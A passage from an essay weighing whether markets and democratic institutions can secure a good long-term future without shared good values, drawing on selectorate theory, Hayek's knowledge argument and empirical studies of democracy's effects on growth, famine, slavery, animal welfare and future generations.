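Most of this assumes that a good outcome requires somebody to care about the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a world in which nobody does. They take wealth as an encouraging precedent, since self-interested people have enriched humanity as a whole by trading, though hardly anyone has tried to. But they doubt that self-interest would produce a great future in the same way, because some valuable things benefit nobody who could pay for them. For example, a buyer might create a useful digital servant with a dull life, but would have no such reason to create a happier being who isn't useful.

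Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about institutions. They compare longtermists to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis. He did not foresee that markets would raise wages or that voters would demand a welfare state. Nobody planned that outcome in detail, and people did not have to agree on an ideal society to reach it.

Goldstein and Salib's case for markets starts from Hayek's argument about knowledge. A powerful computer could combine far more data than a ministry, but much of what an economy depends on is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A woman may not know how much a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. A planner could not have collected that fact beforehand, because it did not yet exist. An AI that knew her well might predict her choice, which would weaken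 the argument. Goldstein and Salib answer that even a perfect planner could not improve on a properly working market for one person without making someone else worse off. They accept that no real market works that well, so they rely on democratic governments to correct market failures.

To explain why a government would bother, they use selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in 2003. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The coalition is about half of a large selectorate in a democracy, but only a tiny part of one in many autocracies.

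Suppose the valley has a thousand voters and a budget of £100,000. The leader can spend it all on a flood wall worth £500 to each resident, or hand it out to supporters. A leader who needs only ten supporters can give each of them £10,000, so the wall will not get built. A leader who needs 501 can give each only about £200, so building the wall pleases them more. The supporters of the leader who needs only ten are also easy to replace, so they may accept less than £10,000 each and let him keep the rest.

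This gives selfish leaders a reason to serve the public, but it does not always work. If the wall were worth £150 to each resident, it would bring £150,000 of benefits at a cost of £100,000, yet the 501 would do better by sharing the cash. The theory also gives a leader no reason to protect the people downstream, who have no vote. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the theory's statistical support disappears after properly controlling for other features of democracy.

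Elections can also make a promise believable. An elite that fears revolution may offer to share its wealth, but the poor know it can go back on the offer once the danger has passed. If the elite gives them the vote, they can keep demanding their share, because the vote is difficult to take away. Goldstein and Salib borrow this argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Because elections can make promises believable and also let people correct mistakes by dismissing a government, they give people with opposed ends a reason to keep the same institutions.

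### Better by what measure

Goldstein and Salib concede that one familiar argument for democracy may weaken. A large electorate can be wiser than its members because voting pools their judgements, but pooling adds little if technology makes each person's predictions very accurate.

The theorems on market efficiency measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer. Goldstein and Salib make a more serious concession when they accept that, if welfare consists instead of pleasure, friendship or art, an efficient market could produce very bad outcomes, especially if poor values became permanent. In Carlsmith's example of a paperclip sect, a market that filled the universe with paperclips would satisfy the sect perfectly and still waste almost everything. Goldstein and Salib's confidence that good institutions can work without good values therefore depends heavily on a theory of welfare that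 many philosophers reject.

Their defence also rests on expected value. They say that liberalism would be the best choice even if it achieved only 10 per cent of what was physically possible, provided no other system did better. By the same reasoning, they should abandon it if they expected another system to achieve 11 per cent. Oakeshott and Nozick, who hold neutrality on principle, would keep their rules even then. But neutrality of this kind gives no assurance that the future will be any good.

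Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, offers a defence of liberal institutions that depends less on forecasting which system will do best. He compares freedom to money, which is worth having even if you don't yet know what you will want to buy. Future people will probably want to live very differently from us, so they especially need options. Schmidt adds that freedom may matter as a form of respect for people who set their own ends. Even if we found a perfect planner, respect would still be a reason to value freedom, though usefulness might not be.

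### Democracy and income

The best-studied result of democracy is its effect on income. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues examined 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and identified 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Comparing a country's income before and after it becomes democratic is misleading, because countries tend to become democratic after an economic slump. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's earlier path of income. They also used regional waves of democracy, which are less likely to result from one country's economic troubles.

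The methods gave similar results. A country that became democratic was about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which means it grew about 0.7 per cent a year faster. Democracies also seemed to invest more and provide better schooling and health care, roughly as selectorate theory predicts.

Later estimates are smaller or less certain. Eberhardt, in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, let the effect differ between countries and found it about half as large. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review by researchers at Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, describes a meta-analysis of 188 studies in which the effect was positive but often lost statistical significance after controlling for education and skills. But if democracy raises incomes partly by improving schools, controlling for education hides some of its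 effect.

The same review reports that autocracies in which one person holds most of the power grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than democracies, while autocracies with stronger institutions grow as fast as democracies. Limits on the ruler may therefore matter more for growth than elections do. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) finds that democracy has reduced growth since 2000, and suggests that populist and protectionist policies have weakened trade and investment. The evidence still favours democracy over personal rule, but the advantage is modest and may not be permanent.

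### Famine, slavery and who has a vote

Amartya Sen argued that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear losing the next election. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while officials hid the bad harvests. In India, about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule, but nothing comparable has happened since independence. Smaller exceptions include the hunger deaths under Malawi's elected government in 2002.

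Chronic hunger attracts less attention than famine. Voters punish a government more readily for a sudden disaster than for a slow one that looks normal. In 1989, Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so.

Elections did even less for people who could not vote. The United States held elections for more than seventy years while slavery continued, and ended slavery only through a civil war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when only a small minority of men could vote. A free press and mass petitions helped the campaigners there, and enslaved people forced governments to confront slavery by rebelling in Haiti and Jamaica. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again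 in 1848.

That reversal suggests that abolition was not bound to last. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British movement owed much to the American Revolution, which made Britons anxious about their country's moral reputation. Without that war, an organised campaign might have come much later. Other historians think economic change would have ended slavery eventually. The later spread of abolition does not show which view is right, because many countries acted under British pressure, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, and so did not decide independently.

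Formerly enslaved people and women could at least argue, organise and strike, but animals can't. In 1900 there was no factory farming, but Moorhouse and MacAskill report that people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californians who voted on the question supported more space for farm animals, but in 2022 about the same share of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Autocracies farm animals in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to democracy. But an institution that corrects mistakes when voters suffer from them is under much less pressure to correct one whose victims are animals.

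People who are not yet born have no votes either, and climate change will affect them most. Narita finds that democracy slows the growth of carbon emissions and energy use, but it also slows the growth of income, so some of the benefit may come from producing less rather than from better climate policy. Courts can sometimes protect the interests of future people. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's climate plans left too much of the emissions cuts to later years. As Schmidt explains, the court relied on a duty to protect freedom over time, so it could defend future Germans without deciding how they should live. Parliament responded by moving its target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

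### What two centuries can show

Even the evidence on income is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, tested how large an effect must be for researchers to detect it reliably in data on about 180 countries since 1800. He randomly paired one country's history of income with another's history of democracy to remove any real connection between the two. He then added an artificial effect of a known size and checked how often the standard method found it.

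Democracy had to make countries about 16 per cent richer before the method detected the effect four times in five. Doucette's range of estimates averaged about 9 per cent. With data on only 75 countries, the effect had to be about 24 per cent to be detected as often. Collecting more years of data does not help much, because most countries have changed their form of government at most twice. When researchers find a smaller effect, they may also greatly exaggerate it, because only estimates that happen to be large will pass the test.

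These studies also compare democracies with dictatorships, not with the best societies people could have built. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the target is narrow, both kinds of government might be achieving a tiny fraction of what is possible, and comparing them would not reveal this.

A good record over two centuries is weak evidence about the next twenty centuries. If liberal institutions faced a 1 in 200 chance of an irreversible mistake each year, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for two hundred years, so a clean record would not be surprising. Their chance of avoiding one for two thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

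The risk may also change. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies did better with free and educated workers, or because Britain and the United States were powerful at the right time. If so, an economy in which machines do the work could favour different values, and we could learn little about which ones from the past two hundred years.
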